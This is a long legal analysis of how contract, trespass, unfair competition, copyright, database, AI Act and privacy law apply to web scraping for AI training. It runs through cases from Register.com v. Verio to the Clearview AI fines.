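A contract claim needs an agreement. Somebody who creates an account and clicks "I agree" has usually made one. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence of agreement, because the site must show that the visitor knew of the terms, or had conspicuous notice of them, and then did something that counted as accepting them.

Repeated visits to a site can be enough to bind a visitor to its terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each reply came with conditions on using the data. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that Verio could not keep taking the data while claiming not to have accepted the conditions. A crawler's operator who has received a lawyer's letter quoting the site's terms is in a somewhat similar position.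 But the operator can answer that it rejected those terms and took only what the server gives to everyone, and courts have not settled whether that argument succeeds.

In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data in *Meta v. Bright Data*, finding that Meta's terms did not prohibit logged-off scraping, the copying of pages that anyone can see without an account. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accepted the terms because it had Facebook and Instagram accounts. But Chen read the terms as governing a person's use of the service through an account, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had logged in to scrape. Meta dropped the rest of the case in February.

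Meta has since changed its terms to forbid automated collection whether or not the scraper is logged in. The change helps Meta against a company with an account, but a scraper that never opens one may never have agreed to the terms. LinkedIn had a stronger case when it won its $500,000 judgment against hiQ, because hiQ had accepted the user agreement and contractors working for it had used fake accounts.

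### When copyright law displaces the contract

A claim for breach of a binding contract may still fail because of preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in substance. A complaint that a company copied some posts is close to a copyright claim, unlike a complaint that it used false accounts or crashed a server.

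The lyrics website Genius lost a contract claim against Google despite strong evidence of copying. Its terms prohibited commercial copying, and it had hidden a pattern in the apostrophes of its transcriptions that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in lyrics that Google displayed. But Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the Second Circuit held that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

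In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup reached a similar result for different reasons. X, formerly Twitter, sued over the scraping and sale of public posts, which its users own and X holds only under a non-exclusive licence. Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024, reasoning that X was using its terms to "entrench its own private copyright system", as ZwillGen quotes him. Those terms would have let X forbid copying that the posts' owners might welcome or that copyright law permits. In November 2024 he allowed X to amend its complaint to pursue alleged harm to its servers, but he did not revive the claims over copying and selling the posts.

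Reddit has avoided that result so far in its separate lawsuit against Anthropic. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit one ought to pay for), trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. She found that the five claims went beyond copying because they concerned how Anthropic had accessed the site, what it had said about its bots, the load on Reddit's servers, and promises to users about privacy.

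Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that parts of the judge's order read like a verdict. She wrote, for example, that the user agreement bound Anthropic. But the order decided only which court should hear the case. It relied on Reddit's allegations, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer them on the merits. Anthropic can probably raise preemption again as a defence in the state court.

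Four months later Engelmayer held that copyright law preempted Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi and Perplexity. Those claims were mainly about reproducing posts. A platform that wants its state-law claims to survive should therefore sue over the manner of access, such as evading rate limits or lying about a bot's identity, and say as little as possible about the value of the text, even though the text is what the parties are fighting over.

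A site that proves a breach of contract may still win only a small award. Contract damages normally compensate for loss, and the site may struggle to show how much one scraper cost it. It could claim a lost licence fee, but that makes the case look more like a copyright claim. Some platforms set damages in the contract. X's terms set $15,000 for every million posts accessed beyond its daily limits, or about $15 million for a billion posts. Courts generally enforce such clauses only if the amount was a reasonable estimate of the harm, and X would still need to prove that the scraper had agreed to the terms.

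### Burden on servers

Trespass to chattels is the civil wrong of interfering with another person's movable property. A server is movable property, so a site owner can sue over what a crawler does to the server without claiming to own the information on it.

eBay made the idea famous in 2000. Bidder's Edge ran a website that gathered listings from many auction sites, and it sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay blocked 169 of its network addresses, but Bidder's Edge carried on through proxies, intermediary computers that hide where a request began. Its crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of eBay's requests and was not bringing the site down. Judge Ronald Whyte granted a preliminary injunction anyway, reasoning that if he allowed this crawler, others would follow and their combined load could impair the system.

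The California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six waves of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel employees. Intel said the messages distracted its staff. The court held, by four votes to three, that distraction was not enough and that Intel had to show that the emails damaged its computers or impaired their functioning, or threatened to. It distinguished *eBay* because the judge in that case had found a threat to the system itself.

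Crawlers have now multiplied as Whyte feared. A popular website may receive requests from dozens of AI crawlers, which together can be expensive to serve even if none of them noticeably slows the site. Each operator can argue that its bot alone would not have strained the server. On rented cloud servers, extra traffic may raise the bill without slowing the site, and it is uncertain whether a higher bill alone meets the harm requirement in *Hamidi*.

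In its case against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times in total, roughly as many visits as eBay received from Bidder's Edge every day. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day, so the bots are unlikely to have slowed the site by themselves. Reddit may have better evidence about particular bursts of traffic, but it has not yet had to prove its allegations.

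Google may have a stronger case on server load. Novaknown estimates that SerpApi's queries make up between 1.5% and 6.5% of Google's search traffic, which equals or exceeds the share that eBay complained of. This estimate should be treated with caution because it depends on Google's allegation of hundreds of millions of fake queries a day. Google nevertheless sued only under section 1201, which offered at least $200 a query, whereas a trespass claim would have compensated it for proven harm to its servers.

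A website suing for trespass must prove harm to a machine and cannot rely on harm to its pages instead. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024) the Ninth Circuit held that copies of a website are not chattels, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit dismisses website framing claim as preempted by copyright* (2024) explains. The strongest trespass claim would come from a small site that one identifiable crawler knocked offline, with logs showing that the crawler returned after a block. Such a site could recover its repair costs and get an injunction, but the damages would be small for a large AI company.

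### China's unfair competition law

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect data as the product of a company's investment. In 2014 a Beijing court ordered the search engine company Qihoo 360 to pay its rival Baidu 700,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) for copying Baidu's pages in breach of robots.txt. Unlike Judge Stein, who likened robots.txt to a sign on a lawn, the court treated it as an industry norm that a competitor should respect.

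Obeying robots.txt does not always protect a scraper from liability in China either. Baidu's crawler followed the file when it collected restaurant reviews from Dianping, a local review site. Baidu then displayed so many of the reviews in its map and search products that users had little reason to visit Dianping. Courts in Shanghai held that this was unfair competition and awarded Dianping 3 million yuan in damages. Some later awards have been larger. The Guangdong High People's Court ordered a company that sold access to data from Weibo, a social network, to pay 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million.

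In scraping cases, Chinese courts often relied on the general duty of good faith and business ethics in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. A revision that took effect on 15 October 2025 added a specific rule on data. It bars a business from using fraud, coercion, evasion or destruction of technical management measures, or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The rule applies only if the conduct harms the data holder's legitimate interests and disrupts market competition.

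Under the new rule, a plaintiff like Google would avoid many of the difficulties it faces in California. The rule protects data that a business "lawfully holds", so the plaintiff need not own a copyright or show that the copyright owners authorized its anti-bot system. Evading a CAPTCHA fits the rule's wording well. Ignoring robots.txt fits less well because the file doesn't block anything, but a court could still call it improper means or rely on the general duty of good faith.

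Competitive harm is probably the harder part to prove in a case about AI training. Dianping could point to its own reviews on Baidu's pages, but a language model may never reproduce the pages it was trained on. A chatbot that retrieves and summarises current reviews would be closer to Baidu's map. Regulators can also fine offenders under the revised law, but the maximum is only a few million yuan. The law now covers conduct outside China that disrupts competition inside it, so a foreign AI developer could be a defendant.

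## Copyright, database rights and the EU AI Act

A crawler that saves a web page makes a copy of it, and copyright lets the owner of the text decide who may copy it. A website that sues for infringement therefore doesn't have to show, as it might under the claims described so far, that the crawler entered a computer without authorization, bypassed a technical lock or agreed to a contract. But it must own what the crawler copied. Reddit and X have relied on other laws because their users own most of the posts.

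The crawler's operator will usually argue that an exception permits the copying. In the United States that exception is fair use, which judges decide case by case. The EU has a specific exception for text and data mining, but a website's owner can opt out of it.

### What counts as copying, and what it can cost

Copyright protects expression, not facts, so anyone may repeat the events in a news report, but the reporter's wording belongs to the newspaper. EU law covers temporary copies as well as permanent ones, so an AI company does not escape liability by deleting the pages after training. By then it has probably copied each page more than once, because training usually involves copying content into a dataset, formatting it and processing it again (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

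American copyright law offers statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. This could worry an AI developer, because a training set may contain millions of works. But owners can ordinarily claim these damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Few website owners register their pages. Since 2024 news sites have been able to register a month of updates together, so a newspaper that plans ahead can qualify fairly cheaply. A blogger who registers only after discovering the copying two years later can usually claim only actual damages, which may be close to zero.

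### Fair use in the United States

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not substitute for the original. The owner's objection is not one of the factors, so the effect of a robots.txt line that disallows scraping is uncertain.

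The best-known ruling on AI training is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Judge William Alsup decided in June 2025. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought millions of printed ones, which it cut from their bindings and scanned. Alsup held that training language models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. Keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not, even if the company later trained on some of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* rightly stresses that Alsup analysed training and storage separately. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies, so no appeals court reviewed his distinction.

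Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had not produced useful evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. But Chhabria thought such evidence would often defeat a fair use defense, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed that concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing authors. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria considered the downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were meant for, so the source of the books did not decide the case.

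On 29 September 2026, an appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and rejected Ross's fair use defence because Ross had trained a system meant to compete with Westlaw.

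The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California or New York, where authors and publishers have brought most of the prominent cases. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rights holders, argues that the ruling matters for generative AI too. That argument has some merit, because Ross lost even though its tool showed users court opinions rather than headnotes. A chatbot that answers questions about the news competes more directly with newspapers than Ross's tool did with Westlaw, and may also repeat some of their wording.

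Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal. A large AI developer can afford to keep litigating until the courts settle the question. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the question as unsettled on 5 November 2026.

None of these cases involved an ordinary crawler collecting public pages, which are neither pirated nor bought. Under Alsup's reasoning, copying open pages would probably be safer than evading a paywall to collect subscribers' articles, which would look much more like piracy. Under Chhabria's reasoning, a developer whose chatbot draws readers away from a publisher might be liable even if it obtained the pages lawfully.

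### Europe's mining exception

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Lawmakers wrote this definition before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers training a language model.

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works, but rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable.

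Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. A commercial crawler can rely on it if four conditions hold:

1. The operator has lawful access to the work.
2. It makes the copies for text and data mining.
3. It keeps them only as long as the mining requires.
4. The rights holder has not expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner".

For online content, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights. If a site has made a valid reservation, a company that copies its protected pages for commercial training needs a licence or another exception. This makes the mining opt-out much more powerful than robots.txt is in American law. The system's weakness is that it permits mining when an owner says nothing, and perhaps also when an owner objects in the wrong format.

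Some legal authority supports treating ordinary crawling as mining. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* notes that the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing that way.

### LAION and the machine-readable opt-out

In the leading case on the format of an opt-out, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, for copyright infringement. LAION had published a dataset of nearly six billion links to online images, each with a text description, which AI developers have used to train image generators. To build the dataset in 2021, LAION downloaded images and used software to check that the descriptions matched. One of those images was a picture by Kneschke on a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

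The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the German version of Article 3. LAION was doing scientific research, so the opt-out made no difference. The court also suggested, though its decision did not depend on this, that ordinary English in a website's terms could be machine-readable, since AI software can understand English.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025, holding that LAION could also rely on the German version of Article 4. It took a stricter view of the agency's terms than the first court had. It held that a reservation must be in a form that software can find and act on, and that Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could do this with ordinary prose. Because the court considered the technology at the time of the copying, the same sentence might be a valid opt-out in 2026. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, a law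 firm's article on a later German case, describes the Hamburg approach to opt-outs as friendly to rights holders, which fits the first court's remark, although Kneschke lost in both courts.

Naming individual crawlers can also be risky. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled on the Dutch publisher DPG Media's claim against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. DPG's robots.txt file disallowed certain AI bots by name, including GPTBot. The court held that this did not reserve DPG's articles against HowardsHome, which the file did not mention. A publisher that wants to reserve its work against all mining should say so in general terms, although a general ban in robots.txt may also exclude search engines.

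The EU Court of Justice may soon give national courts firmer guidance. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the court, discussed how owners can opt out. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he accepted robots.txt as a common method and mentioned Google-Extended, a name that a site can put in the file to refuse the use of its pages for Google's Gemini models. A reservation in the terms of service could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

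That last condition affects many websites. In the SCRAPEBENCH study, most of the sites that prohibited scraping did so only in their terms. If prose counts, those terms might be enough to opt the sites out of commercial mining across the EU. If it doesn't, crawlers can ignore most of those prohibitions without infringing copyright. For a site that can edit its robots.txt file, reserving its rights there is safer than relying on its terms.

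An opt-out in robots.txt also applies to a website rather than to a work. Kneschke could not edit the stock agency's robots.txt. A newspaper can opt out on its own site, but the same article may appear on an aggregator that allows crawlers. Cornelißen mentions a new shared robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. It should make opting out simpler, but it covers only training and must appear on every site that hosts the work.

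### GEMA and copies inside the model

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, has won two cases by focusing on what models reproduce rather than how companies collected the data. It sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", were enough to make ChatGPT produce the words. On 11 November 2025 the court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, meaning that it contained them in a form users could recover. The court treated this as a copy under German law, even though the model stores numerical weights rather than text.

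The court then distinguished between stages of AI development. It held that the mining exception covered compiling a dataset, including turning crawled pages into machine-readable text, but not reproducing whole works in the model during training, because OpenAI didn't need those copies to analyse anything. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since users had produced them without elaborate prompts.

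The judgment requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose related revenue and pay damages. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000, which is a small sum for OpenAI. But removing particular songs from a trained model is difficult, and disclosing the revenue would help GEMA calculate a licence fee. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

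GEMA won a second time on 31 July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Suno admitted that it had copied the six disputed songs from YouTube by stream-ripping, a technique that gets around YouTube's protection and saves the stream as a file. The Munich Regional Court again found memorisation. Because Suno had trained its models in the United States, the court also applied American fair use law to that training, and rejected the defence. Bristows report that the court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs were very similar to the originals and competed with them.

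The court even ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training within the United States. It relied on a special German rule about where collecting societies may sue, which does not help a newspaper or photographer suing alone. Suno can appeal, and the court has not yet set any damages.

A website owner would probably find these cases hard to repeat. Famous lyrics appear on the web thousands of times, which makes a model more likely to memorise them, and a short test can show convincingly that it has. An ordinary article that appeared once may leave no recoverable text in a model. Its publisher would then have to rely on the copying done by the crawler, which the Munich court regarded as text and data mining.

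### Like Company v. Google

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google used articles from its websites to train Gemini and to answer users' questions between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers.

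Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised it in a Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advised the court to refuse to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits training. According to Cornelißen, this applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out and access to the material was lawful, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or circumventing technical protection.

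Szpunar's view is in tension with the first GEMA judgment, which excluded the training phase from the exception. The two can be partly reconciled, because training may be lawful in general while a model that keeps whole song lyrics goes further than mining requires. If the court adopts Szpunar's view, OpenAI will have a better argument on appeal that the Munich court read the exception too narrowly.

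Szpunar was readier to find infringement in the chatbot's answers. Press publishers in the EU have a separate right over online use of their publications, which protects their wording but not the news itself. In his view, retrieving an article to answer a question may infringe that right if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall or a technical block on scraping. It may also infringe the right if the answer repeats the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible precautions.

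The first situation matters a great deal for a crawler that ignores robots.txt. Szpunar refers to *effective* technical measures, and robots.txt probably doesn't qualify. A site may therefore need both robots.txt to opt out of training and an actual block to keep its articles out of chatbots' answers.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that many publishers cannot realistically block anything. He counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a cited source. Szpunar assumed that publishers would be in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their news, but acknowledged that a publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose its place in search results. Schrepel's criticism is convincing for Google but weaker for OpenAI, which runs separate crawlers for training and search.

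The judges have begun deliberating and do not have to follow the opinion, although they often do. After they rule, the Budapest court will still have to decide what Google did.

### The database right and the Data Act

A website's operator may own a right in a collection of text even if it doesn't own the text itself. The EU's 1996 database directive protects a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically and individually accessible, if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. An archive of restaurant reviews could qualify even if customers wrote every review. The right lasts for 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

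Money spent creating the contents of a database does not count towards the investment required for the database right. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice refused to count the cost of drawing up lists of runners for races that the Board organised. By the same logic, a newspaper's spending on writing articles probably does not count, but a jobs website can count what it spends on gathering and checking vacancies from employers.

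The owner can prevent extraction of the whole database or a substantial part. A part can be substantial because of the amount taken or the investment it represents. Taking small parts is also unlawful if the scraper does it repeatedly and systematically in a way that conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably harms its maker. A training crawler that works through an entire site will often extract a substantial part.

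However, copying a substantial part of a database does not always infringe the database right. *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021) concerned a search engine that indexed job advertisements from several websites, including CV-Online's, and showed users links and basic details. The Court of Justice accepted that the search engine extracted and reused a substantial part of CV-Online's database, but held that CV-Online could object only if this threatened the company's ability to recoup its investment. National courts must balance that interest against the interests of users and competitors in accessing information and building new products from it.

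This test is easier to meet against some AI services than others. A chatbot that answers "which plumbing jobs are open in Riga?" from a jobs site's listings may take the visits that pay for the listings. A model trained once on the same pages threatens the site's income much less, because the pages soon go out of date. The owner would need evidence of lost revenue, and would have trouble separating the loss caused by one developer from the loss caused by others. American websites have similar trouble proving loss under the CFAA.

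The mining exception also applies to the database right, so a site that hasn't opted out may lose its claim. The right also belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU, such as European companies or residents, so an American platform cannot normally claim it, however much it has invested.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives ordinary websites no claim against crawlers. It mainly helps people obtain the data that their connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, produce. Its remedies against someone who gets data by deception or by exploiting gaps in technical protection belong to holders of data covered by the Act's sharing rules, and those rules do not cover a newspaper's public archive. The Act reduces protection in one respect, by preventing manufacturers from using the database right to withhold the data that connected products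 generate.

### The AI Act's copyright duty

All the remedies above depend on an owner who is willing to sue, but the EU's AI Act gives developers duties that a regulator can enforce. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting mining opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires it to publish a summary of the content used for training. The duties took effect in August 2025, but for models already on the market at that point, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

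A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duty more specific. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, not to circumvent effective technical measures such as paywalls, and to accept complaints from rights holders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The robots.txt promise concerns crawling for data mining and model training, so a company can probably keep it while using a separate program that ignores the file to fetch pages users ask for.

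The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these duties intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for the biggest technology companies it is billions of euros. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, also let it demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Losing access to the European market might deter a developer more than the fine.

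In late 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone parts of the AI Act "in key respects" (Judge-Raza and Leong, 2026, *EU AI Act Conformity Key For Cos. Despite Enforcement Delay*). The proposed delays were mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the proposal would not change the copyright duties or the maximum fine for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, a short time for an investigation in which the provider has a right to reply. The 3% maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a developer with a weak copyright policy should expect to pay.

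A website owner cannot claim money directly under the AI Act, but complying with the Act is not a defence to infringement. In the Suno case, the Munich court held that a provider can meet its transparency duties and still be liable for copying.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so a developer might try to avoid the mining opt-out by copying and training in a country without one. In England, Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it could not prove that the training had happened there. Recital 106, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that a provider selling a model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever the training took place, so that companies cannot gain an advantage by training under laxer rules than Europe's.

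Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties alone. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that Article 53 does not mention this extraterritorial reach. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, argues that the recital therefore describes a wider reach than the Act provides. If a company copies and trains entirely in another country, that country's copyright law governs the copying, and releasing the finished model in Europe involves no further mining. Quintais thinks it would be strange to punish a company for not respecting a European opt-out that did not legally apply to it.

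Other scholars defend the recital as a condition of entering the market. The EU regularly requires imported products to meet its standards, and the Act applies to models supplied in the EU wherever the provider is based. This is a good argument for requiring a copyright policy and for fining a provider that has none. It is a weaker argument for calling the foreign copying an infringement of European copyright, and a website owner could get damages only for infringement.

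Where the crawling takes place also matters. Quintais accepts that EU law should apply if part of the mining has a clear connection with EU territory, and gives web scraping as the most obvious example. A crawler in Virginia that downloads pages from a server in Frankfurt arguably has such a connection. But large websites often keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, so the crawler may have downloaded its copy from a server in Virginia.

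However far the Act reaches outside the EU, its copyright duties apply to model providers, not to organisations that only collect data. They therefore do not cover LAION or Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes enormous archives of web pages. A developer can train on such an archive without sending a crawler to any of the sites in it. The developer's copyright policy is supposed to respect those sites' opt-outs, but a site may have changed its robots.txt file or closed by the time the developer downloads the archive.

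## Privacy fines against scrapers: Clearview AI and OpenAI

Copyright belongs to whoever wrote a page or bought the rights to it, while privacy law protects the people the page describes. Someone named in a news article can therefore object to a crawler copying it even if the newspaper does not. The EU's main privacy statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Public regulators enforce both and can impose fines without proof of financial loss.

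### Why scraping public pages needs a legal basis

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and processing includes collecting, storing and sorting it. The regulation has no general exemption for information that is already public. Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. The UK Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) records that nobody in the case disputed that the scraped photographs were personal data. The tribunal that first heard the case classed scraping them as "collection". Names and biographical details in scraped text are also personal data, so a training crawler will collect personal data from almost any large website.

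Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data must have one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but an AI developer can't realistically ask everyone whose name appears on the web. Developers therefore rely on "legitimate interests". This ground applies if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Building a useful model will normally count as a lawful interest. The main disputes are about whether the developer could have managed with less personal data, and whether people who posted something years ago would reasonably expect a company to train on it.

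The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify AI training. It listed excluding websites that object to scraping through robots.txt among the measures that may help a developer pass the balancing test. Ignoring robots.txt could therefore weaken a developer's position under the GDPR, even though an American judge has compared the file to a sign on a lawn. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier to rely on legitimate interests for AI.

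In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interests to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The decision is of limited help to scrapers, because Meta could notify its own users and give them a way to object, whereas a crawler's operator usually cannot contact the people named on the pages it copies.

Scraping sensitive information is harder to justify. The GDPR restricts the use of data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters, and of biometric data (such as face measurements) used to identify people. One exception covers information about themselves that a person has "manifestly made public". A patient's own blog post about her illness may qualify, but a neighbour's post about it does not, and a crawler cannot easily tell the two apart.

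Regulators can also act against the scraped website. In November 2022, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million because Facebook's design had let scrapers collect details of about 533 million users. Meta, which had its European headquarters in Dublin, was much easier to find than the scrapers.

### Foreign companies and maximum fines

The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, and Article 3(2) extends it to foreign companies whose processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. The rule on goods and services covers OpenAI, for example, because it offers ChatGPT to Europeans. A foreign company that scrapes Europeans' data and sells it only to American customers falls outside that rule, so a regulator has to show that its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour in the EU.

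For the more serious breaches, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK's fixed maximum is £17.5 million, with the same 4% alternative. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €400 million. For a start-up, €20 million may be more than it earns in a year. Regulators can also order a company to stop processing and delete the data it holds, which could do more damage than the fine.

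### What Clearview did

Clearview AI's crawlers copy photographs from public web pages, along with the page's address and any caption. If the photograph comes from social media, they also take the profile's name and description. Software converts each face into a list of numbers, and similar faces get similar lists. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the system returns up to 120 similar ones with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's job, friends or religion. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, and by one estimate it was growing by 75 million a day.

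Clearview's own general crawler skipped sites whose robots.txt files disallowed search engines. But the company also got images from outside contractors, whose scrapers ignored those files. Neither kind of scraper bypassed passwords. A company can therefore claim that its own crawler respects robots.txt while still receiving images from sites that disallow crawling.

In May 2021, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* set out complaints that Privacy International and allied groups had made to regulators in five countries. All five regulators found Clearview's practices unlawful, although Austria's imposed no fine. The Netherlands, which was not one of the five, later imposed the largest penalty.

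| Country | Date | Penalty | Payment status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| UK | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Appeal pending |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| France | 20 October 2022 | €20 million | No payment reported |
| France | 10 May 2023 | €5.2 million for disobeying the earlier order | No payment reported |
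| Netherlands | 3 September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued | No payment reported |

Excluding the Dutch penalty for continued violations, the EU fines total €95.7 million, nearly half of Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. They are hard to collect because Clearview has no office or known assets in the EU, and courts in one country generally do not collect another country's fines. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", and it has not been enforced so far.

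In December 2021, the French regulator gave Clearview two months to stop processing the data and delete it. When Clearview failed to comply, the regulator imposed the €20 million fine and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. It later claimed €5.2 million in these daily penalties. This increased the amount Clearview owed but gave France no new way to collect it.

### The British litigation

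Clearview contested the UK fine, arguing that the law did not apply to a foreign company serving foreign police and security agencies. British organisations had run 721 searches during a free trial between June 2019 and March 2020, but Clearview had no UK customers by the time of the fine.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner, ruled for Clearview on 17 October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring, because its customers used the search results to find out where people were and what they were doing. But it held that the customers' law enforcement and national security work was outside the scope of EU law, and that Clearview's processing was therefore outside it too.

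The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. It read the exclusion as marking the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and saw no reason to extend it to a private American company because of its customers. It also held that Clearview itself monitored behaviour. The judges compared its database to a hotel lobby camera, which monitors people even if nobody watches the recording, because the hotel keeps it for possible later use.

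This reasoning is convincing for a database organised by face. It is much less convincing for a crawler that gathers text for a language model, because the dataset is not organised by person and the developer may not intend to profile anyone. A regulator pursuing the maker of a chatbot would do better to rely on the service the company offers to Europeans.

Clearview's barrister had also argued that it would be futile to legislate for foreigners outside the country. The judges answered that EU lawmakers had expressly chosen to apply the GDPR to companies abroad. That is a good answer about what the GDPR means, but it does not help regulators collect fines from those companies.

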